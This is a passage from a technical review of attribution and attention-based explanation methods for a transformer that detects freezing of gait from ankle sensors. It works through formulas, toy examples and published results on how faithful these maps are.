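Personal baselines can make attribution scores hard to compare, however. Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, used integrated gradients on a model that detects when a person switches tasks. They argue that the model's output for the baseline should be neutral and the same every time, because otherwise scores from different inputs are not comparable. If each baseline came from the patient's own walking, that output would usually differ between patients.

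Preprocessing can also change what zero means. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average from their network's training images, so a zero image represented an average image. If a gait pipeline subtracts each channel's average over the training data, zero represents the average reading from many differently worn sensors instead of free fall. That average may not match any position a real ankle held.

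### Shapley values and GradientSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a model, switch the readings one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, and note how much the score moves at each switch. The Shapley value of a reading is its average effect over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [F(S and i) − F(S)]

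M is the number of readings, S runs over every group of readings that leaves out i, and F(S) is the score when only the readings in S have their actual values. For the toy detector with baseline (0, 0), whichever reading is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and adding the other doesn't change it. Each reading therefore gets 1/2, whereas integrated gradients gave 2/3 and 1/3. Both pairs are complete, since each sums to the total change in score.

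*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values. It shows that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, and an absent input must get zero. The third condition, consistency, is that an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

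The exact calculation is practical for a model with seven blood values, like the one Haas and colleagues showed to cardiologists, which has 128 combinations of inputs. A freezing window with 1,536 readings has about 10⁴⁶² combinations, so any practical method has to approximate. A common shortcut treats the readings as independent of each other, which is false for samples taken a hundredth of a second apart. Replacing one sample in the middle of a step with a value from another recording produces a spike that leg movement could not cause, and the model's response to that spike may be a poor guide to its response to real gait.

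One way to reduce the number of combinations in a Shapley calculation is to treat segments of the signal as the players. Eight segments of 0.16 seconds each have only 256 combinations, but the attribution map then has only eight blocks.

GradientSHAP uses gradients instead. It estimates expected gradients, a method that Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, developed to avoid relying on a single baseline:

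EGᵢ = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

This method averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from a dataset, using a random point on the line from each baseline to the input instead of computing the full integral. If half the baselines are free fall and half are standing still, the attributions in the toy example are 0.53 and 0.22. They add up to 0.75, the difference between the model's score of 1 and its average baseline score of 0.25. The attributions generally differ from exact Shapley values, as they do here, but the two agree for a linear model with independent inputs.

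Expected gradients replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a dataset to draw baselines from, although Erion and colleagues say it eliminates the choice. Drawing baselines from all the FM-FoG windows would compare a freeze partly with other freezes, so drawing only from windows of ordinary walking gives a clearer comparison.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also measures differences from a baseline, which they call the reference, but it avoids the long sum over points. It runs the model on both the reference and the input and compares each unit's output between the two. It then works backwards, dividing the change in the final score among the inputs so that their contributions add up to the total change.

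For a unit with one input, the basic rule, called Rescale, uses the ratio of the two changes:

multiplier = (change in output) / (change in input)

In the toy detector, the weighted sum goes from 0 to 3 and the score from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. The input x1 contributes 2 to the change in the sum and x2 contributes 1, so their attributions are 2/3 and 1/3. In this example, a single backward pass gives the same result as integrated gradients.

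DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can give different scores on larger networks because DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, meaning it can score two networks differently even if they compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), whose outputs are always equal. At the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Two training runs could in principle produce detectors that behave identically but get different DeepLIFT maps.

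The Rescale rule and integrated gradients can also give all the credit to one input when the output depends on two. Suppose a detector measures trembling in each leg and outputs the smaller value, so that it raises an alarm only when both legs tremble. With readings of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and a baseline of zero, both methods give all the credit to the left leg. A clinician might conclude that the symptom is one-sided. DeepLIFT's alternative rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each leg half the credit, as Shapley values do. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. For this detector, the equal split seems better, since the alarm requires both legs to tremble.

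Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, needs no separate reference input and no derivatives. It treats the score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back from layer to layer without losing any. The basic rule for the share that unit k passes back to unit i is

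Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where a is a unit's output, w is the weight of a connection, and the sum covers every unit that feeds into k. Each unit thus gets relevance in proportion to what it sent forward. In the toy detector, x1 sent 2 and x2 sent 1, so the score of 1 splits into 2/3 and 1/3.

Gait researchers have used the method. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents it as a way to give neural networks the transparency of a linear model, whose output is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ. *Combining 3D skeleton data and deep convolutional neural network for balance assessment* applies the same basic rule to walking data.

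The rule's attributions depend heavily on how the engineer writes the network. The engineer could also write the toy detector as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − 0.5·x2). At (2, 2), this ReLU outputs zero, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none to the readings. This agrees with Shrikumar and colleagues' finding that the original rules amount to gradient times input, apart from a scaling factor.

The rule also fails when the sum in the denominator is zero, and it gives huge scores when the sum is close to zero. A common fix is to add a small number, ε, to the sum's absolute value. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses ε = 1 in its final layers. With that value, the toy scores shrink to 0.5 and 0.25, and a quarter of the relevance is lost.

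Transformers need further rules because the basic rule assumes that a unit adds up separate contributions from the units below. In an attention layer, the input affects both the attention weights and the values they multiply, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit between the two.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up fine detail in return for a clearer link to the predicted class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and produce a grid of responses, or feature map, for each filter. They observed that gradient maps for "cat" and for "dog" in the same photograph can look almost identical. Their method works on the last convolutional layer, where the maps still preserve position but respond to larger things, such as parts of objects:

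αₖ = average over all positions of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the feature map of filter k, and αₖ measures how much that filter matters to the class. The final ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 × 14 cells for two standard image networks, so software enlarges it to the size of the image.

An engineer can apply the technique to a transformer such as FM-FoG by treating the 128 numbers in each token as filters and the 128 time steps as positions. If FM-FoG's final layer is linear, αₖ is proportional to that layer's weight for number k, and the map shows how much each token in the last attention layer added to the score.

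For gait, the map has one value per time step and cannot separate the left foot from the right, or rotation from acceleration, because the network mixed all twelve readings in its first layer. After six layers of attention, the token for a given moment also contains information from the whole window, so a high value at 0.9 seconds does not necessarily mean that anything important happened then. In a detector with a single output, the ReLU also removes the moments that counted against freezing, which a clinician who disagrees with an alarm might well want to see.

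### From scores to a map

Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP score each of the twelve channels at each time step. Twelve traces are too many for a busy clinician, so the engineer has to combine them. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among an image's colour channels, and Sundararajan and colleagues aggregated the scores over the channels. If one axis scores +0.3 and another −0.3 at the same moment, adding the scores gives zero and the moment looks unimportant, while taking the largest absolute value makes it look important. Adding the scores, however, preserves completeness.

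Summing also reduces the problem of sensor orientation. If a strap slips and the sensor tilts by 30 degrees, gravity goes from 9.8 m/s² on one axis to 8.5 on that axis and 4.9 on another. The second axis then differs from an upright baseline by 4.9 m/s² even if the patient is motionless, and may receive attribution. An engineer can build the baseline from the direction of gravity measured while the patient stands still, but the sensor tilts with the shin at every step, so a fixed baseline matches its orientation only some of the time.

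The score for a single axis has little anatomical meaning unless the engineer knows how the sensor was positioned on the leg. Rotating the recording's axes and adjusting the model to match changes the integrated gradients score for each axis, but not the sum over the accelerometer's three axes. Four coloured traces, one for each accelerometer and gyroscope, would therefore be easier to read and more stable than twelve. If the strap slips in real use, however, the model is not adjusted to match, and the prediction itself may change.

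Colour and smoothing also need care. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few extreme values can leave the rest of a map almost black, so they capped the scores at the 99th percentile. That cap would affect about 15 of the 1,536 scores in a freezing window. Arends and colleagues smoothed their electrocardiogram maps with a 31-sample filter, which spans 0.06 seconds at 500 samples a second. At FM-FoG's 100 samples a second, the same filter would span 0.31 seconds, more than two cycles of trembling at 8 Hz, and would blur the pattern that a neurologist hopes to see.

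When windows overlap, each moment gets several scores, which have to be combined. If a new window starts every 0.32 seconds, a given moment falls in four windows of 1.28 seconds. Bach and colleagues had the same problem with images, which they divided into overlapping tiles 102 pixels wide, starting every 34 pixels. They averaged the maps where the tiles overlapped.

Averaging attributions across windows works less well for summarizing a long recording when position within a window matters. It matters in FM-FoG because the training labels depended on the final 30% of each window. The start of a freeze could therefore raise a window's score if it comes at the end but have little effect if it comes early. Averaging hides this difference, and the averaged attributions no longer add up to the change in any single prediction. To explain one alarm, it is better to show the attribution map for the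 window that triggered it.

### Rhythm

An attribution map over time can make a continuous tremor look like a series of separate events. For example, a detector might measure tremor energy by squaring the 128 readings from one gyroscope channel and adding them up. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each reading a score equal to its square. These scores are correct and add up to the detector's output, but a 5 Hz tremor passes through zero ten times a second, so the map shows about 13 bright spots in 1.28 seconds, with dark gaps between them.

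The alternative is to score frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites the window as a mixture of steady waves, and its inverse recovers the original signal. An engineer can place the inverse transform in front of the detector as an extra first layer and compute integrated gradients for the strength of each wave. Because the transform is linear, a straight line from baseline to input remains straight, so the frequency scores add up to the same total as the time scores. The energy detector's map becomes one or two tall bars near 5 Hz, which a neurologist can compare with the 3–8 Hz range of trembling during freezing.

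A frequency chart doesn't show when in the window the trembling occurred. A 1.28-second window separates frequencies 0.78 Hz apart, which puts seven of them between 3 and 8 Hz. Halving the window would locate the trembling more precisely but double the spacing to 1.56 Hz. Showing a time map beside the frequency chart avoids having to choose, but gives clinicians a second picture to read.

Neither picture shows how the model combined its inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic a network uses. For example, a detector might respond to trembling only when the stride has also shortened. Integrated gradients would attribute the prediction to both, but the scores wouldn't show that the response to trembling depends on the shortened stride.

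### The cost on a phone

Computing a gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass. A rough assumption is that the two together take about three times as long as FM-FoG's 14-millisecond prediction, or about 42 milliseconds per gradient. On that assumption, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Gradient calculations per window | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 0.04 seconds |
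| DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation | About 1 | 0.04 seconds |
| Grad-CAM | Part of 1 | Under 0.04 seconds |
| SmoothGrad or GradientSHAP, 50 samples | 50 | 2 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 20–300 points | 20–300 | 0.8–13 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points and 50 baselines | 2,500 | 105 seconds |

More than about 30 gradient calculations take longer than the window lasts, so the phone could not explain every window with the slower methods. Attribution takes considerable computation even on a powerful computer. Arends and colleagues describe it as several orders of magnitude more demanding than prediction, and they limited their test set to 250 patients partly for that reason. Averaging over baselines also slows training. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that using expected gradients with 32 reference samples during training took about 130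 times as long as using a method that needs only one gradient.

For freezing of gait, there is little reason to compute attribution maps on the phone. The patient doesn't need a map to respond to the vibration, and the neurologist may not look at the alarms for weeks. The phone could save the raw readings from each window that triggered an alarm, which would take about 3 kilobytes per window at two bytes per reading. A computer at the clinic could then run the slower methods with more than one baseline.

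## Attention maps and how to read them

FM-FoG also proposes to show clinicians maps of the model's attention. These maps take almost no extra computation because the model already computes its attention weights for every prediction. The bright parts are often not the reasons for the decision, though the word "attention" can lead readers to assume they are. Researchers have proposed several ways to turn the weights into something closer to an explanation.

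### What one map contains

An attention layer turns each token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much the tokens draw on one another, and values hold the information that passes between them:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens, which is high when the query of one matches the key of the other. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of its row, so every row of A adds up to 1. For example, scores of 0 and 1.39 become weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Row i of A holds the weight of each token's value in the output for token i, which is row i of O.

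A raw attention map is the matrix A drawn as a grid of coloured squares. FM-FoG has eight heads (parallel sets of weights) in each of six layers, so one window produces 48 maps of 128 × 128 squares. A bright column means that many time steps give high weight to the same time step. A bright line parallel to the diagonal means that each time step gives high weight to another a fixed interval away. Trembling at 5 Hz repeats every 20 time steps, so a head that compared each cycle with the previous one would produce a line 20 squares from the diagonal.

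Attention maps are attractive for rhythmic signals because they can show a relationship like that, which an attribution map over time cannot. But no clinician will read 48 grids per alarm. The usual shortcut is to average the heads and then the columns into a single coloured strip over the signal, which removes the lines in the grids.

The strip can also mislead, because a high weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. If two tokens have weights of 0.2 and 0.8 but values of 10 and 0.5, the first contributes 2 and the second 0.4. The weights are the same whichever answer the reader wants explained, so the maps for "freezing" and "no freezing" are identical, and a bright moment may have lowered the probability of a freeze.

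### Following attention through the layers

Raw attention has a further problem in the upper layers, where each token already contains information from many others. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) demonstrated this on a transformer with the same dimensions as FM-FoG's. The model read the start of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural, with 96% accuracy. Abnar and Zuidema blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between this change and raw attention averaged 0.69 in the first layer, but only between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

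Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways of tracing attention back to the input. The simpler one, attention rollout, takes account of skip connections, through which each layer adds its input to its output. Part of every token therefore passes through a layer unmixed, and rollout assumes that half of it does. It averages the heads, averages each layer's matrix with the identity matrix (in which every token draws only on itself), and multiplies the results with later layers on the left:

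rollout = (0.5·A₂ + 0.5·I) × (0.5·A₁ + 0.5·I)

The calculation for an invented model with two tokens and two layers fits in a small table.

| Matrix | Row for token 1 | Row for token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, A₁ | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A₁ averaged with identity | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Second layer, A₂ | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A₂ averaged with identity | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| Rollout | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.375, 0.625 |

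The top row of the rollout is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, so rollout gives more weight to token 1. A map of the last layer alone has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which favor token 2. If the model bases its prediction on token 1, only the rollout map identifies the right token.

The reversal depends on how much of each token is assumed to bypass each layer through the skip connection. Multiplying the two matrices without the identity gives 0.48 for token 1 and 0.52 for token 2, so token 2 still leads. The tokens tie if the share that bypasses each layer is one-sixth, and token 1 leads if it is larger. The true share depends on the sizes of the vectors that each layer adds together, which the attention weights do not include.

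How the model reaches its final answer also matters. FM-FoG averages all its tokens, so both rows would count. The averaged rollout is almost exactly 0.50 for each token, while the last layer alone would give 0.35 and 0.65.

The second method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the most that could flow from an input token to the output. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, token 1 gets 0.6 by the direct path and 0.2 through token 2, for a total of 0.8. Token 2 gets 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The method calculates each total separately, so they need not add up to 1. Rescaled to do so, they become 0.62 and 0.38, much the same as for rollout. Flow is far slower. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies its computing time by about 16, compared with about four for rollout.

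In Abnar and Zuidema's small model, the correlation with the blanking test at the last layer was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The improvement was much smaller in a larger pretrained language model that classified sentence sentiment, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

### Bringing in the prediction

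Rollout and flow use only attention weights, so they still can't separate evidence for a freeze from evidence against one. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, added that information by combining gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation. The following year the same three researchers found that they could drop the relevance propagation. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use this rule for each layer:

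Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

∇A is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. R starts as the identity matrix and accumulates relevance from the first layer to the last.

In the example, the last layer's weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If increasing the first weight raises the freezing score by 1 per unit and increasing the second lowers it by 0.5 per unit, the products of weight and gradient are 0.2 and −0.4, so only token 1 counts toward freezing in that layer. For the opposite answer, "no freezing", the signs reverse and only token 2 counts. A neurologist who disputes an alarm would want both maps, and one set of gradients is enough to draw them.

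Chefer and colleagues compared methods by removing pixels from ImageNet photographs, starting with the least relevant according to each method, and tracking the accuracy of a vision transformer, which uses image patches as tokens. Removing these pixels first should lower accuracy only slightly, so a larger area under the accuracy curve is better. The areas were 45.6 for raw attention, 53.1 for rollout, 54.2 for their 2020 method and 54.6 for their 2021 method. Most of the gain on this test came from combining the layers, and gradients added little.

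Gradient-weighted attention scores whole tokens, so, like Grad-CAM, it cannot show which foot or which axis mattered. Layer-wise relevance propagation can, if it has rules for dividing credit inside an attention layer. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supply three:

- **Products of weights and values.** Each factor gets half the credit. If a weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, the output of 4 splits into 2 and 2, as it would under Shapley values with a baseline of zero.
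- **Normalisation layers**, which rescale the numbers between steps. Relevance passes through unchanged.
- **Softmax.** The score xᵢ gets xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ ΣR), where sᵢ is its softmax output, Rᵢ is the relevance arriving at that output and ΣR is the total.

The softmax rule doesn't pass all the relevance back to the scores. For example, scores of 0 and 1.39 give outputs of 0.2 and 0.8. If the second output has a relevance of 1, the scores receive 0 and 0.28. The other 0.72 goes to a hidden constant, because softmax gives both tokens a weight of 0.5 even when both scores are zero. Achtibat and colleagues prefer this loss to earlier rules that forced all the relevance onto the scores, because most of those rules can be numerically unstable.

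AttnLRP needs only one backward pass, and it reduces to gradient times input with altered gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses it in this form on a forecasting transformer. One pass could score all 1,536 readings in a window from an ankle sensor. But because the method multiplies by the input, a reading of zero always scores zero, so a gyroscope on a motionless foot can never appear on the map.

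Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods by replacing tokens with a neutral value, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant. They measured faithfulness as the area between the two resulting curves of the model's confidence. A random order scores about zero.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.07 |
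| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −2.22 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −3.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (2021) | 2.60 | 9.79 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

Rollout did much worse than chance on the language model, but it may not do so on a freezing detector. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in models such as LLaMA, where each token can attend only to those before it. FM-FoG's tokens attend to the whole window, so the vision transformer is the closer comparison.

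AttnLRP's new attention rules contribute little to its lead on images. An earlier method from *XAI for Transformers* (2022) passes no relevance through the attention weights and scored 2.53 on the same photographs. With the noise-reducing rule that AttnLRP uses in the other layers, the earlier method scored 6.06, almost as high as AttnLRP. Engineers must tune a setting in that rule for vision transformers, and a team explaining predictions from gait signals would probably have to check whether it needs tuning there too.

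*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) also found that relevance propagation for transformers had ignored the encoding of each token's position. This could matter a great deal in FM-FoG, whose training labels depended on the end of each window. The model may have learned to use a token's position as well as its readings, and a map that omits the relevance assigned to position would hide this.

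### Does attention explain a prediction?

The debate over whether attention explains predictions began with language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that processed text word by word in both directions, then applied a single attention layer. One task was to detect diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

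Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and changing the weights did not consistently change the prediction. In the text classification tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was higher, 0.65 to 0.81, in simpler networks that did not combine information across words before the attention layer. For one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". Jain and Wallace found that weights concentrated on "was" instead left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

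Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's evidence on correlations but not their argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a trained part of the network computes the weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. They also argued that attention offers one explanation, not necessarily the only one, since many different weightings of 179 words, the average length of a film review, can produce the same single number.

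They then tested whether the models needed attention. Fixing every attention weight to the same value reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. They concluded that for tasks like sorting news, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Anyone who plans to show clinicians attention maps from a freezing detector could first retrain it with equal attention weights to see whether performance drops.

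In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. For diabetes, the network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the original weights and 0.404 with equal weights. They also trained whole models to match the original's predictions while using different attention weights. In the simpler network, those weights reached only 0.503 for diabetes, although they did as well as the originals for anaemia. So the original weights usually held information about which words mattered, and usually more than the alternatives did.

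Neither side had tested a transformer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned networks with one attention layer, and questions using attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist. The case for raw weights is weaker in transformers because their upper layers attend to tokens that are already mixed with one another, much like the words in Jain and Wallace's less successful networks. Abnar and Zuidema's low correlations also suggest this.

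Researchers now broadly agree that raw attention weights alone are not enough to explain a prediction. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the point that a token can receive high attention without mattering to the predicted class. But methods that combine attention with gradients did well in Achtibat and colleagues' tests, so the weights are still useful as one input. How closely an explanation must match the model still depends on how "explanation" is defined, as it did in 2019.

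Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran experiments with people to test whether attention maps increase trust and reliance. They considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and still concluded that the maps were unsuitable for this purpose. More trust isn't always desirable, but the result is a problem for developers who propose attention maps as a way to gain it.

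### Attention on wearable events

Two studies from 2026 apply these ideas to signals from body sensors. Ouyang and colleagues, whose requirement for a neutral baseline is discussed under integrated gradients, recorded 11 people doing everyday activities in a laboratory for about 12 hours. Smart glasses tracked their eye and head movements, and annotators marked 725 moments when a person switched tasks. Software converted the signals into ten kinds of event, such as a blink or a still head, and each event became a token with a start time and a duration. The transformer then predicted whether a two-second window contained a switch.

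Ouyang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the attention weights rather than the sensor readings, with zero attention as the baseline. They argue that this baseline is not neutral in an ordinary transformer, because the other heads stay active if the method scales one head at a time, and skip connections carry the tokens past the attention layer even when attention is zero. They therefore built a model with a single head and removed the skip connection around it.

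With all attention weights at zero, this model's output was 0.424. In one window without a switch, a long period without head movement contributed −0.423, which lowered the output to 0.001. Contributions can be added this way because the starting output is always the same. It is less clear that 0.424 is neutral. Ouyang and colleagues call it neutral because it is near the middle of the range, but about 34% of the windows contained a switch, and a different training run could produce a different starting value.

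On average, a still head had the largest effect (−0.348), followed by the head speeding up (+0.286) and slowing down (+0.157). Models retrained on these three events alone reached an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.909 for all ten events and 0.776 for the other seven, which all came from the eyes. This shows that head movements carry most of the predictive information, but it doesn't test whether the scores were faithful to the original model, because retraining produces a different one.

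The annotators may also be part of the reason. They used visible behaviour to identify task switches, and people usually lift or turn their heads when they change tasks, so the model may have learned the movements the annotators noticed. A freezing detector's attributions could similarly reflect the habits of the experts who labelled its data.

The scores were fairly stable. Ouyang and colleagues trained 165 models, with 15 random starts for each participant left out, and the agreement between single models was 0.744 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging the scores over all 165 models raised this to 0.998, but 0.744 is the relevant figure because a clinic would use one model. The simplified design seems to have lost little accuracy. A standard time-series transformer reached an AUROC of 0.918 on the same data, and its difference from the simplified model was not statistically significant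 with 11 participants.

FM-FoG has several heads in each layer, so it can't borrow this method without a redesign.

### Four attention methods on a pulse detector

RhythmFormer estimates a person's pulse from a video of the face, using tiny changes in skin colour with each heartbeat. Its attention is sparse, so each region of the video draws on only the 40 highest-scoring regions, and the model sets the remaining weights to zero. Chen and Nordling (2026) trained it on videos of 30 people. Their paper, *Explaining RhythmFormer*, compares four explanation methods on 141 clips of about five seconds from 12 other people. The methods are raw attention, rollout, flow and Beyond Intuition, which corrects rollout for the size of each token's value and multiplies the result by integrated gradients for the last layer's attention.

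One study measured how much of each map fell on skin, the only place where the pulse signal can be. It also measured faithfulness with a coefficient called SaCo, which ranges from −1 to 1. SaCo is computed by dividing the image into eight groups of pixels, masking each in turn, and checking whether masking the groups with higher scores changes the predicted pulse wave more.

| Method | Median share on skin | Median SaCo |
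|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Rollout | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Flow | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Beyond Intuition | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Rollout filled in every connection that the model had set to zero. If region A gives no weight to region B but gives weight to C, and C gives weight to B, then multiplying the attention maps across layers links A to B. These added connections made up about 48% of the weight that rollout assigned between different regions. Chen and Nordling call this leakage. Correcting for the size of the values reduced it, which raised the median share on skin from 0.57 to 0.68.

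"Leakage" may be too harsh a word, though, because information can travel from B to A through C. Rollout also matched raw attention on SaCo, despite the restored connections. The share on skin measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Map quality was at best weakly related to prediction accuracy. SaCo did not detectably correlate with heart rate error (all correlations were within 0.04 of zero), so clinicians could not use it to spot unreliable readings. The share on skin correlated weakly with the accuracy of the pulse wave, at 0.31 for rollout and 0.24 for Beyond Intuition. Because the 141 clips came from only 12 people, the tests probably overstate the significance of these correlations.

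Beyond Intuition, the most faithful method on average, also had the worst single failure. On a clip in which the person rubbed an eye for six of the 160 frames, it scored −0.53, meaning that the regions it marked as important tended to matter less than the others. When Chen and Nordling replaced those frames with neighbouring ones, its score rose to 0.76, and the other three methods rose from between 0.03 and 0.15 to around 0.8. People with Parkinson's disease who wear a sensor at home will produce many such disturbances, which were rare in this study's UBFC-rPPG videos of seated subjects under steady lighting.

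## Computational tests of whether attributions are faithful

Chen and Nordling computed faithfulness scores for the pulse detector by masking parts of a video and measuring how much the prediction changed. Masking is one of four kinds of test that researchers run on attribution methods. None depends on an expert's opinion of an attribution map, so they come closer to measuring faithfulness than plausibility.

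An agreement test applies several attribution methods to the same prediction and correlates their maps. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods for electrocardiograms, argues that if two methods produce different maps for the same model and recording, one of them follows the model less closely than the other. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because methods with similar formulas can share faults.

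A stability test trains the network again from different random starting weights and compares the old and new maps for the same recording.

A randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random numbers, which should change the attribution map completely because nothing the network learned is left. A related version trains the model on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits both versions to Adebayo and colleagues, who found in 2018 that some popular methods for images failed. It calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task.

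A perturbation test replaces the parts of the input that have the highest attribution scores and measures how far the model's performance falls. Engineers can also run it in reverse, starting from a blank input and adding the highest-scored parts first.

Most of these tests were first used on images. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) published the first benchmark to compare saliency methods systematically across several types of neural network on time series with many channels. They found shared weaknesses in the methods and proposed a way to adapt the methods to time series. In 2026, Arends and colleagues ran all four tests on electrocardiograms.

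### Twelve methods and 90 heart models

The data were 873,710 electrocardiograms from 192,257 patients at the University Medical Center Utrecht. Software reduced each ten-second recording to one representative heartbeat. Arends and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no model for each of nine findings, such as atrial fibrillation or a slow heart rate, and repeated the training ten times with different starting weights. All 90 models were convolutional networks, so none of the results below comes from a transformer. The average AUROC was above 0.95 for every finding.

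The methods agreed poorly. Integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad correlated at 0.96 with GradientSHAP, but their formulas are closely related. Correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different quantities, so Arends and colleagues treat this test as describing the methods, not measuring their correctness. Still, a cardiologist who sees one map cannot know that another standard method would have shaded a different part of the heartbeat.

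The maps were moderately stable across retrained models, with average correlations between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by a finer gradient map, had the lowest average at 0.29, and SmoothGrad had the highest at 0.82. Even for normal rhythm, where only a few parts of the heartbeat should matter, the average over all methods was 0.57.

Arends and colleagues see a conflict here with implementation invariance, the rule that models with identical outputs must get identical attributions. But two models with the same AUROC can still give different outputs for many patients, and a faithful method should give different maps for models that work differently. Low stability is therefore weak evidence of unfaithfulness. It is still a practical problem, since a neurologist could see a new explanation for an old recording just because the manufacturer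 retrained the detector.

A developer can make attributions look much more stable by testing them with noise instead of retraining the model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Do RUL explanations hold up?*, 2026) trained small networks to predict a jet engine's remaining life from its sensor readings. Adding 5% noise to the readings barely changed the attribution maps, with a rank correlation of about 0.98 for every method. When they trained the same recurrent network a second time, the correlation was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion, which blanks out small patches of the input and records the change in output.

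Some newer methods include a trained component, which adds another source of variation. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns from a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Even with the model and the dictionary fixed, retraining the part that selects the patterns changed their ranking somewhat (rank correlation 0.87).

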